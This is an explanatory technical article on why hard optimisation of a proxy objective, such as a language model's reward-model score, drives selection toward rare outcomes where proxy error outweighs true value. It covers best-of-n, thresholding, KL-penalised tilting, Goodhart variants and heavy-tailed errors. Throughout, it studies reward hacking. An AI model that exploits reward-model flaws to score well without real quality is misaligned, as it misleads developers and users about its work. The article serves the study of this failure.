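# Why hard optimisation of a proxy objective leads to rare and extreme outcomes

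## Proxy objectives, search and optimisation pressure

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they actually want. Schools try to raise test scores because nobody can measure learning directly. Companies that build language models optimise them for scores from a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences to grade answers. A proxy may match its goal closely in ordinary cases but diverge from it in the unusual cases that a hard search for high scores finds. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the real quality falls.

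More search can make results worse even when nothing else changes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of maths problems, and used a reward model to select which answer to submit. As the number of answers grew, the share of correct submissions rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%.

### True value, proxy score and error

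Let V be the true value of an outcome, meaning how good it is by the designer's own standard, and let U be its proxy score. The error is X = U − V. This notation follows *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The designer needs a proxy because they can compute U for any outcome but cannot compute V. Signs vary between papers, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap" as V − U, the negative of X.

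A constant error does no harm, because if every outcome scored 0.3 too high, the ranking would stay the same and a search would pick what it would have picked with V itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which V ranks the outcomes. The harm depends on how X varies between outcomes, and above all on whether X is large where U is large.

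The base distribution describes how often each outcome occurs before any optimisation. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible answer to a given prompt. An outcome is rare if its base probability is low, and "out of distribution" if that probability is zero or close to zero. Such outcomes can still be good, as a brilliant proof is. Both terms are relative to the base distribution, so an answer that one model almost never writes may be routine for another.

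Some authors measure "out of distribution" against the reward model's training data. Yu and colleagues describe a reward model that roughly agrees with V on typical answers but can give atypical ones high scores for spurious features such as formatting. The training data can in principle differ from the base model's own answers, but their experiment uses those answers as a stand-in for it, so the two reference points nearly coincide there.

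*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a score as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over a base distribution, which is the behaviour sampled from a base policy. A policy is the rule by which a system acts. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes because the two go together under ordinary driving. But an outcome that occurs once in a million times barely affects the correlation unless its score or true reward is enormous, so a high correlation puts almost no constraint on how good very rare outcomes are.

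### Three models of optimisation

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search favours high proxy scores. Researchers commonly use three mathematical models of it, each with one parameter that sets the pressure.

In best-of-n, the dial is the number of candidates. The system draws n outcomes independently from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest U. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that a given outcome y wins. Let F(y) be the base probability of drawing something that scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the base probability of drawing something that scores strictly lower. With finitely many outcomes and no ties,

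P(y wins) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats y, and the subtraction removes the cases in which y was never drawn.

An even simpler method is to condition on a threshold. The search discards every outcome with U below some level t and keeps the rest in their original relative proportions. Raising t increases the optimisation pressure. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe an agent that chooses randomly among acceptable actions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets the threshold by quantile, keeping the top fraction α of outcomes by score and increasing the pressure by shrinking α towards zero.

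The remaining model, a penalty for moving away from the base distribution, needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimised distribution P and a base distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues use a coin-like example. A model outputs 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, and 1 scores higher. Under best-of-2, the output is 0 only if both draws are 0, which has probability ¼. The divergence is then 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) = −0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131 nats. Under best-of-4 it is 0.46 nats. However large n becomes it never passes log 2, or 0.693, because selection can at most double the probability of an outcome that already had probability ½.

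By the same reasoning, producing an outcome of base probability p every time takes log(1/p) nats of optimisation pressure. That is 0.69 nats for an even chance, 3.9 for one in fifty and 13.8 for one in a million, so the pressure required grows only logarithmically as outcomes become rarer.

The penalised search chooses the distribution π that maximises

E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the base distribution and β > 0 sets the price per nat. A small β means strong pressure. This is the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure by which developers train a language model against a reward model. Its exact solution is an exponential tilting of the base distribution: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β). The ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes therefore changes by a factor of e raised to their score difference divided by β, and an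 outcome with zero base probability keeps zero probability.

Nobody can sample exactly from a large language model's tilted distribution, because the normalising constant is a sum over every possible continuation of the text (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025). Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution by drawing n candidates and picking one at random, with weights that grow exponentially in the score. With steep enough weighting, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for a fixed weighting, its KL distance from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

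KL divergence from the base model also gives a common scale for comparing optimisation methods. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n sampling this divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For best-of-100, the bound is about 3.6 nats.

### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand, in which a model has only three possible outputs to a prompt. V is the probability that an output is acceptable. The proxy is U = 0.6V + 0.4S, where S is a spurious feature that human raters happened to reward.

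| Output | Base probability | V | S | U | X = U − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

This proxy would look good in a test on ordinary samples. The correlation between U and V across the base distribution is 0.88, and in 98% of draws the output is A or B, which U ranks correctly. But output C has the lowest true value and the highest proxy score, 0.02 above the next highest.

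Gans solves the problem with a KL penalty. Best-of-n makes the mechanics easier to see. From lowest score to highest the order is B, A, C, so the formula for the winner gives

P(B wins) = 0.49^n
P(A wins) = 0.98^n − 0.49^n
P(C wins) = 1 − 0.98^n.

With n = 1 there is no selection, and the expected true value E[V] is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. With n = 4, A, B and C win with probabilities 0.865, 0.058 and 0.078, so E[V] = 0.778 + 0.035 + 0.031 = 0.844. With n = 100, B almost never wins and C wins 86.7% of the time, so E[V] = 0.133 × 0.9 + 0.867 × 0.4 = 0.466.

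| n | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | E[U] | E[V] | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| 19 | 0.681 | 0.000 | 0.319 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.867 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 3.10 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Collecting terms shows why the two columns part ways:

E[U] = 0.64 − 0.02 × 0.98^n − 0.14 × 0.49^n
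E[V] = 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.98^n − 0.30 × 0.49^n.

Both powers shrink as n grows. Both have a minus sign in E[U], so the expected score can only rise, but in E[V] they have opposite signs. The 0.49^n term comes from output B, which a few draws are enough to weed out, and its rapid decay produces the early gain in E[V]. The 0.98^n term comes from the chance that C has not yet been drawn, which decays slowly, so the loss arrives late. E[V] peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards the selected output is worse on average than one drawn without selection.

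Those two numbers match two definitions of reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues say that it starts at the point beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL keep rising, which is n = 4 in this example. *Correlated Proxies* counts it as reward hacking only when true reward is below that of the base policy, which first happens here at n = 19.

E[V] also ends up at 0.4 under the other two models of optimisation. A threshold just above 0.48 removes B and raises E[V] to 0.88, but a threshold just above 0.62 also removes A and drops E[V] to 0.40 in one step. With a KL penalty, E[V] is 0.82 at β = 0.1, 0.86 at β = 0.05, 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. It tends to 0.4 as β goes to zero, the limit that Gans reports.

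C's rarity affects when the damage comes, but not whether it comes. If C had a base probability of one in a million, best-of-n would need about 693,000 draws for C to win half the time, but the true value would still approach 0.4 as the number of draws grew. That limit does depend on C's score margin over A. If C had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, it would never beat A, and unlimited search would select A, with a true value of 0.9. In a finite example like this one, the search ends at the single top-scoring outcome, and a correlation over ordinary samples gives almost no information about that outcome.

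Khalaf and colleagues list four possible courses for expected true value as n grows: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and decline from the start. Their theorem that best-of-n permits no others, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, is too strong. A counterexample has four outputs, in rising order of score, with true values 1, 0, 1, 0 and base probabilities 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001. The winner's formula gives an expected true value of 0.51 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.92 at n = 300 and almost zero at n = 100,000. A single turning point requires that V not alternately rise and fall as the score rises.

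An intermediate amount of pressure was best in Gans's example, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result under the name "Goldilocks' Law". There is always some proxy that beats the status quo, however little information about the true reward goes into it, provided that the agent is constrained tightly enough. The theorem does not show whether a given proxy meets this standard, or how much pressure is right.

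### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it to steer the economy. The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Neither version explains why the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished four mechanisms in an online essay, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) presented simple models of them.

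Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If U equals V plus a random error, selecting for high U selects partly for high V and partly for errors that happen to raise U, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score. In auctions, this is called the winner's curse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it in robot control, where comparing more candidate actions makes the top score more likely to be an overestimate. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, where the noise is normally distributed, selection still raises V on average, but by less than the scores suggest. This shortfall occurs with every inexact measure.

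Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A designer may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to data whose curvature was negligible in the observed range, or the relation itself may change at some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings come out too low.

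Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as a teacher altering the grades in the register, which raises the measure without increasing learning. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law matter most for hard search because selection alone can produce them. Best-of-n, thresholds and exponential tilting all reweight a fixed set of outcomes. They don't change how the proxy U is connected to the goal V, and they don't require an opponent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), which still uses the fourfold division, concludes from this literature that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure and comes from the proxy rather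 than the optimiser's intentions.

Output C in Gans's example is a case of extremal failure because the proxy ranks the common outputs correctly but a rare one incorrectly. Pure noise can eliminate the gain from selection, even though it is known as the mild variant. Whether it does so or only reduces the gain depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed, which describes how quickly very large errors become improbable.

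## How selecting the best of many candidates reaches rare ones

Errors in the tail matter only if a search reaches them. A short calculation shows how far into the tail best-of-n selection reaches, and the answer is the same for every proxy that produces no ties.

### Where the winner lands

Replace each outcome's score by its quantile u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. An outcome at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of ordinary outcomes. Without ties, a single random draw is equally likely to have any quantile between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

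p(u) = n · u^(n−1).

Khalaf and colleagues use this change of scale to analyse reward hacking, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. The best of 64 candidates lands above the 99th percentile with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%, compared with 1% for a single draw. The average quantile of the best of n candidates is n/(n+1), which is 0.985 for n = 64.

Without selection the density would be 1 everywhere, so its value is also the factor by which selection changes how common each outcome is. Best-of-64 makes outcomes at the very top 64 times as common. The factor falls to 1 at about the 94th percentile. Outcomes below that become rarer, and those with a median score almost disappear.

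The formula doesn't contain the scores themselves because best-of-n uses only their order. Doubling or cubing every score therefore leaves the winner unchanged. A search with a KL penalty does depend on the size of the scores.

The two methods look more alike on the quantile scale. Near u = 1, the factor u^(n−1) is close to e^(−(n−1)(1−u)), so best-of-n is roughly an exponential tilting by rank. Khalaf and colleagues get a closer match by drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. When scores are uniformly distributed, the result's KL divergence from the original distribution is at most 0.007 nats larger than that of the exact tilting with the same average score.

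### The cost in nats

The winner's density also gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution. It is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the density:

KL = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n−1) · E[ln u].

For a single random draw, −ln u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the largest u and therefore the smallest of n such values, and the smallest has mean 1/n. So E[ln u] = −1/n, and

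KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

This formula is exact when there are no ties and no single outcome has positive probability. Otherwise, it is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed. For their model with two equally likely outputs, the formula gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, while the true value is 0.46 nats.

A search that always sampled from the top 1/n of the base distribution would have a KL divergence of ln n nats from that distribution. For large n, the divergence of best-of-n is almost one nat lower, because the winner falls outside the top 1/n in about 37% of runs.

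### How high the top score is

Turning quantiles into scores requires a distribution. The usual reference case is the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected top score of n draws is the integral of x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1), where φ is the Gaussian density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. This integral has no simple closed form for general n.

| Candidates n | Expected top score | √(2 ln n) | KL cost (nats) |
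|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 5.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 12.82 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.45 | 6.79 | 22.03 |

Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the expected top scores for 10, 100 and ten billion candidates. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) provides a check on the first two by tabulating the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n draws. This gap, which by symmetry is twice the expected maximum, is 3.078 for n = 10 and 5.015 for n = 100. For sample sizes up to 100 million, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum as (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which is 3.24 for a thousand candidates and 4.87 for a million.

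The expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n). Many texts quote this upper bound as the expected maximum itself, but Gwern calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". It is 39% too high at n = 10 and still 8% too high at n = 1 million.

Shifting a standard Gaussian up by s gives it a KL divergence of s²/2 nats from the original, and no other distribution with an average of s has a smaller divergence. A search that produces a divergence of K nats can therefore raise the average score to at most √(2K). Best-of-n produces a divergence of less than ln n, so its expected top score stays below √(2 ln n). Using the exact divergence instead of ln n lowers the bound at n = 100 from 3.03 to 2.69.

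The blogger tsvibt, in *The power of selection*, gives the rule of thumb that the best of n draws is about as extreme as an outcome with a one-in-n chance in a single draw. The one-in-a-million level of a Gaussian is 4.75, slightly below the table's average of 4.86 for the best of a million draws. The average best score rises slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.5 with a hundred to 5 with about two million.

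Real scores are never exactly Gaussian, and the difference grows with distance from the mean. tsvibt gives the example of counting heads in 1,024 fair coin flips. The count follows the Gaussian closely near the mean but can never be more than 32 standard deviations above it, because that would already require every coin to come up heads.

### How small probabilities become near certainties

Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, used Gaussian draws to show how selection raises small probabilities. He put the chance that a random draw exceeds 4 at about 0.006%, and the chance that the largest of a great many draws does so at very close to 100%. His 0.006% is the chance of landing more than 4 standard deviations from the mean in either direction. The chance of exceeding +4 is half that, about 0.003%, or one in 31,600.

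If a single draw passes some level with probability p, at least one of n draws passes it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that at least one draw scores above 4 is 3% with 1,000 draws, 27% with 10,000 and 96% with 100,000. With a million draws, the chance of getting no such score is about 2 in 100 trillion. Most of the increase happens when the number of draws is around 1/p, where p is the chance that a single draw scores that high. A search that has never produced a given kind of outcome may therefore produce it almost every time after a hundredfold increase in candidates.

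Without strong optimisation, it rarely matters whether a claim holds in 99.99% of cases or in all of them. But a strong search can make the remaining 0.01% the usual result, so Garrabrant argued that work on AI alignment needs some of a mathematician's precision as well as experiments.

This argument applies only to failures that tend to occur with high scores. If one answer in 10,000 contains a mistake unrelated to its score, the best of a million answers still has a one in 10,000 chance of containing that mistake. Positive errors in the proxy itself usually do occur with high scores. Since U = V + X, a positive error X raises the score U unless a lower true value V cancels it out.

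Selecting the best of n candidates can make an outcome at most n times as likely. An outcome with a base probability of one in a billion therefore still has a probability below one in a thousand when the best of a million candidates is selected.

That ceiling applies to a search that can only choose between whole outcomes. tsvibt calculates how much further a search can go by selecting each part separately, using chromosomes as the example. Suppose a score is the sum of 23 independent Gaussian parts of equal variance. Taking the best of 100 candidates for each part and combining the winners gives a total √23 × 2.51 ≈ 12 standard deviations above the mean. This uses 2,300 partial candidates, while the best of 2,300 complete candidates would reach only about 3.5. A random draw would reach 12 standard deviations less than once in 10^32 attempts.

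Selecting 23 parts separately gives a KL divergence of 23 × 3.62 = 83 nats, compared with 22 nats for best-of-ten-billion. The number of candidates is therefore a poor measure of optimisation pressure for methods that accumulate improvements in stages, such as evolutionary search and reinforcement learning.

### What an extreme winner looks like inside

An answer can have an extreme total score without being extreme in any one feature. Suppose a proxy adds up 10,000 independent features of an answer, each with a standard Gaussian distribution across ordinary answers. The total has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so a total 5 standard deviations above the mean is 500 units above it, which works out to 0.05 units per feature on average.

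Inspecting the features one at a time would reveal almost nothing unusual about the extreme answer. About 52% of its features are above average, compared with 50% in an ordinary answer. The number of features more than 2 standard deviations above average rises from about 228 to about 256, and the largest single feature from about 3.85 to 3.90. These small shifts add up to a total that only one ordinary answer in 3.5 million reaches.

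The shift spreads across many features because the nats needed to move a Gaussian feature's average grow with the square of the distance. The density at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so moving one feature's average by x takes x²/2 nats. Moving all 10,000 features by 0.05, a total of 500 units, takes 10,000 × 0.05²/2 = 12.5 nats. Getting the same 500 units from a single feature would take 500²/2 = 125,000 nats.

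tsvibt makes the same point with geometry. The joint density of independent standard Gaussian features depends only on the distance from the origin, so the most likely way to reach a given total is the point closest to the origin. If all features carry equal weight, that point has equal coordinates. If the weights differ, each feature shifts in proportion to its own weight. A weighted score of 10 standard deviations could consist of one feature at +9 and 19 others at +1 each. As tsvibt notes, small gains on many scores are extremely cheap.

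Dependence between features weakens this result. If every pair of the 10,000 features had a correlation of just 0.01, the features of an answer whose total was 5 standard deviations above average would shift by an average of 0.5. That is ten times the shift for independent features, because selection would push up whatever the features have in common.

When features are heavy-tailed, by contrast, a very high total most likely comes from a single huge feature. For example, features can also have mean 0 and variance 1 but exceed x with probability 0.096/x³ once x is above 0.58. For large x, each feature is then only eight times as likely to exceed x/2 as to exceed x, which does not make up for needing two such features instead of one.

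With 10,000 such features, the chance that a single one contributes 500 units, or 5 standard deviations of the total, is about 10,000 × 0.096/500³, or 8 in a million. The chance of reaching that total through many small shifts is still roughly the Gaussian value, 0.3 in a million, so a single large contribution is more than 20 times as likely to be the cause. At 3 standard deviations, many small shifts are the more likely cause, with a probability of about 1,350 in a million, compared with about 36 in a million for a single large contribution. Even with heavy tails, a moderately high total usually comes from many small shifts, and a single large contribution becomes the more likely cause only at more extreme totals.

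A filter that flags any feature with an unusual value would catch most of the extreme winners in the heavy-tailed case but miss almost all of them in the light-tailed case. An outcome can therefore be out of distribution as a whole even though none of its individual features is unusual.

### Why average accuracy can miss a defect at the top

Let Q(u) be the average true value of outcomes at quantile u. The expected true value of the winner is Q averaged with the winner's density:

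E[V] = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

Now compare two proxies for which Q is identical except in the top fraction d of scores. The winner comes from that top fraction with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. If true values range from v_min to v_max, the two expected true values differ by at most

(v_max − v_min) · (1 − (1 − d)^n) ≤ (v_max − v_min) · n·d.

Gui and colleagues prove this bound and show that some proxies reach it. When n is much smaller than 1/d, a defect in the top fraction d hardly affects the result, however bad it is, but when n is much larger than 1/d, almost every selected output comes from that fraction. Output C in Gans's three-output example fits this pattern. It makes up the top 2% of the base distribution, so 1/d is 50, and it is selected 64% of the time at n = 50.

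Developers often grade a reward model by how frequently it ranks two answers in the right order. For a defect in the top 0.1% of scores, that test and best-of-n give very different impressions:

| Test | Share of cases that involve the top 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Ranking a random pair | 0.2% |
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% |
| Best-of-5,000 | 99.3% |

Even if the proxy got every comparison involving that top 0.1% wrong, its accuracy on random pairs would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. A test with 3,000 pairs could not detect a drop that small, because the sampling error would be about 0.7 points for a proxy with 80% accuracy.

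Testing best-of-n can reveal problems only up to the number of candidates tested. An extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best, so going from n to n + 1 candidates mainly tests the proxy near its n/(n + 1) quantile. Gui and colleagues prove that results up to a given n cannot rule out a later decline. For any curve of true value against n, there is another proxy whose curve is almost identical up to that point but ends up no better than random choice. They therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested. For example, Yu and colleagues' experiment with up to 512 answers per problem could hardly have revealed a defect confined to the top one in 100,000 answers, because such answers would have won only about 0.5% of the time.

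The bound shows that a reward model can be accurate on average but defective at the top, but not how often this happens in practice. Gui and colleagues tested for it in 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. They compared the quality of the top eighth of answers with the average, and used the result to predict where a lower n would give better results on separate data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this prediction scored 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. In those data, reward models that failed at the top were mostly also poor on average. But with only 32 answers per prompt, the test had little power to find defects much rarer than one in 32.

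## How the tail of the proxy's error decides what is gained

The quality of the top-scoring outcomes depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. In the simplest case, the error X is independent of the true value V, so good and bad outcomes are equally likely to have an error of any given size. Real proxies often break this assumption, and selection can then do more damage than it could if the errors were independent. But the independent case isolates the effect of the error's tail.

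### Gaussian errors

Suppose that V and X both follow Gaussian distributions with mean zero. Among outcomes with a given score U, the average true value is

E[V | U] = U · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

For a fixed score u, the log-density of a split into a value v and an error u − v is −v²/(2Var(V)) − (u − v)²/(2Var(X)) plus a constant. The most likely split is at the peak, where v/Var(V) = (u − v)/Var(X), and solving for v gives the formula. The log-density is quadratic in v, so the peak is also the average. On average, the score therefore divides between value and error in proportion to their variances.

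If the true value V has variance 1 and the error X has variance 4, the correlation between the proxy U and V is only 0.45. On average, a fifth of any proxy score is true value and the rest is error.

| Candidates n | Winner's expected score U | Expected true value V | Expected error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.87 | 2.17 | 8.70 |

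As n grows, the winner's score overstates its true value by more, but its expected true value still rises. In general, best-of-n raises the expected true value to ρ · SD(V) · m, where SD(V) is the standard deviation of V, ρ is the correlation between U and V, and m is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. Ranking the candidates by V itself would raise it to SD(V) · m.

Because of the noise, we still need to choose from about 2,000 candidates using this proxy to do as well as choosing from ten by true value. The proxy's top choice out of 100 also has a below-average true value about 11% of the time.

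### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this disappointment in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in lukeprog's blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

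The optimizer's curse weakens as the options move further apart, because errors then decide the choice less often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulate three options with equally spaced true values. When neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21, and at three they are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for a spacing of one standard deviation, because of a mistake in the simulation.

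Unbiased estimates don't prevent the curse. An estimate U is unbiased if, for an option with a given true value V, the estimates average out to V. But the decision maker knows the estimate and wants the true value. In the Gaussian case, E[U | V] = V, but E[V | U] is only a fraction of U.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it on the estimates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. In the Gaussian case, this means multiplying each score by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). This reduces the expected top score in the table from 5.61 to 1.12, the winner's average true value.

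If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage changes the forecast but not the choice, because the scores stay in the same order. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of lukeprog's post gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50, which is accurate to within about one coin. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two random numbers of up to 20. In the reader's draw, these labels ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the highest label gets 45 coins, while someone who discounts the noisy labels picks the first box and gets about 50.

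Other readers objected that the remedy depends on a prior, which may be wrong too. The prior can sometimes be estimated from the data. For example, if the errors are independent and their variance is known, Var(V) equals the variance of the scores minus the variance of the errors. Hierarchical Bayesian models are based on this idea of estimating the prior from data, and the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper used one. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

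A wrong assumption about the tail of the error is harder to detect from ordinary data. Shrinking every score by the same factor is correct when V and X are Gaussian, and it always keeps the highest-scoring candidate ranked first. With heavier-tailed errors, that candidate may not be the best choice.

### What an extreme score implies

Suppose that every outcome is either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), and that 20% of the base distribution is good. An outcome with score s is either a good one with an error of s − 1 or a bad one with an error of s. If p is the density of the error, the odds that the outcome is good are

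(0.2 / 0.8) · p(s − 1) / p(s).

The ratio p(s − 1)/p(s) measures how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1. For a standard Gaussian error, the ratio is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit as s increases. For a Laplace error with density proportional to e^(−|x|), it is e, or about 2.72, at every score above 1. For a Student t error with three degrees of freedom, whose density eventually falls like 1/x⁴, it shrinks towards 1 as s increases.

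The table gives the chance that an outcome with a given score is good. In the last column, 999 errors in 1,000 come from the Gaussian and one comes from the Student t distribution.

| Score s | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student t error | Gaussian with 0.1% Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% | 53% |
| 4 | 89% | 40% | 39% | 89% |
| 6 | 98% | 40% | 33% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 40% | 27% | 27% |
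| 50 | 100% | 40% | 21% | 21% |

At a score of 10, a bad outcome needs an error of 10 and a good one needs an error of 9. Under the Gaussian, the larger error is about 13,000 times less likely, so the outcome is almost certainly good. Under the Student t distribution, it is only 1.5 times less likely, so the score is only weak evidence about whether the outcome is good. At a score of 50, the two errors are almost equally likely under the Student t, and the chance that the outcome is good is nearly back to the base rate of 20%.

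The last column shows how little contamination this takes. Up to a score of 4, the contaminated proxy matches the purely Gaussian one at this precision. But almost all errors above 5 come from the rare Student t component, so the highest scores are poor evidence of quality. Only about one outcome in 64,000 scores above 5, so a test with a few hundred candidates would almost never reveal the problem.

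With Student t errors, the chance that an outcome is good is highest, at 44%, when the score is about 2.3. Someone who knew the error distribution would therefore choose a candidate with a score near 2.3 over one with a score of 50. Bayesian shrinkage still works, but only if the model of the error includes its heavy tail.

### The three regimes for a bounded true value

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any V that has a maximum. They describe the tail by how fast the logarithm of the error's density falls as the error grows, −d/dx ln p(x), and assume that this rate approaches a limit, which may be infinite. The limit determines the average true value of outcomes with extreme scores and of the best-of-n winner as n grows.

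| Error distribution | Fall in ln p per extra unit of error | Limit of the average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | grows without limit | the maximum of V |
| Laplace with scale b | stays at 1/b | a plateau between the base average and the maximum |
| Student t, power law or log-normal | shrinks to zero | the base average |

As in the two-value example, an outcome with one more unit of true value needs one unit less error to reach the same score. Under Gaussian errors, this reduction multiplies the outcome's probability by a factor that grows with the score, until only the best outcomes are likely to have produced it. Under Laplace errors, the factor is always e^(1/b), so the plateau is the average of V after reweighting the base distribution by e^(V/b) (an exponential tilting by true value). Under heavy-tailed errors, this effect disappears as scores rise, and outcomes with extreme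 scores have the same mix of true values as the base distribution.

The three regimes also differ in speed. Under Gaussian errors, progress towards the maximum is very slow. If V is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln n), so halving it requires raising the number of candidates to roughly the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Under exponential tails, the shortfall from the plateau shrinks geometrically, so extra candidates soon become useless. Under a Student t error with ν degrees of freedom, the excess over the base average eventually shrinks like n^(−1/ν), so heavier tails bring a faster return to that average.

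Gui and colleagues tested these predictions in simulations with up to 512 candidates, six levels of correlation between score and true value, and V spread evenly over an interval. With Student t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value rose and then fell at all six levels. With Gaussian errors it kept rising, and with Laplace errors it never showed a statistically supported decline. It also kept rising with Student t errors of 30 degrees of freedom, even though the theorem guarantees an eventual return to the base average. At n = 512, the factor n^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 for 30 degrees of freedom, compared with 0.08 for 2.5.

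A higher correlation delayed and reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Reducing all errors by the same factor lets a designer search more, but it does not change the limit under heavy-tailed errors.

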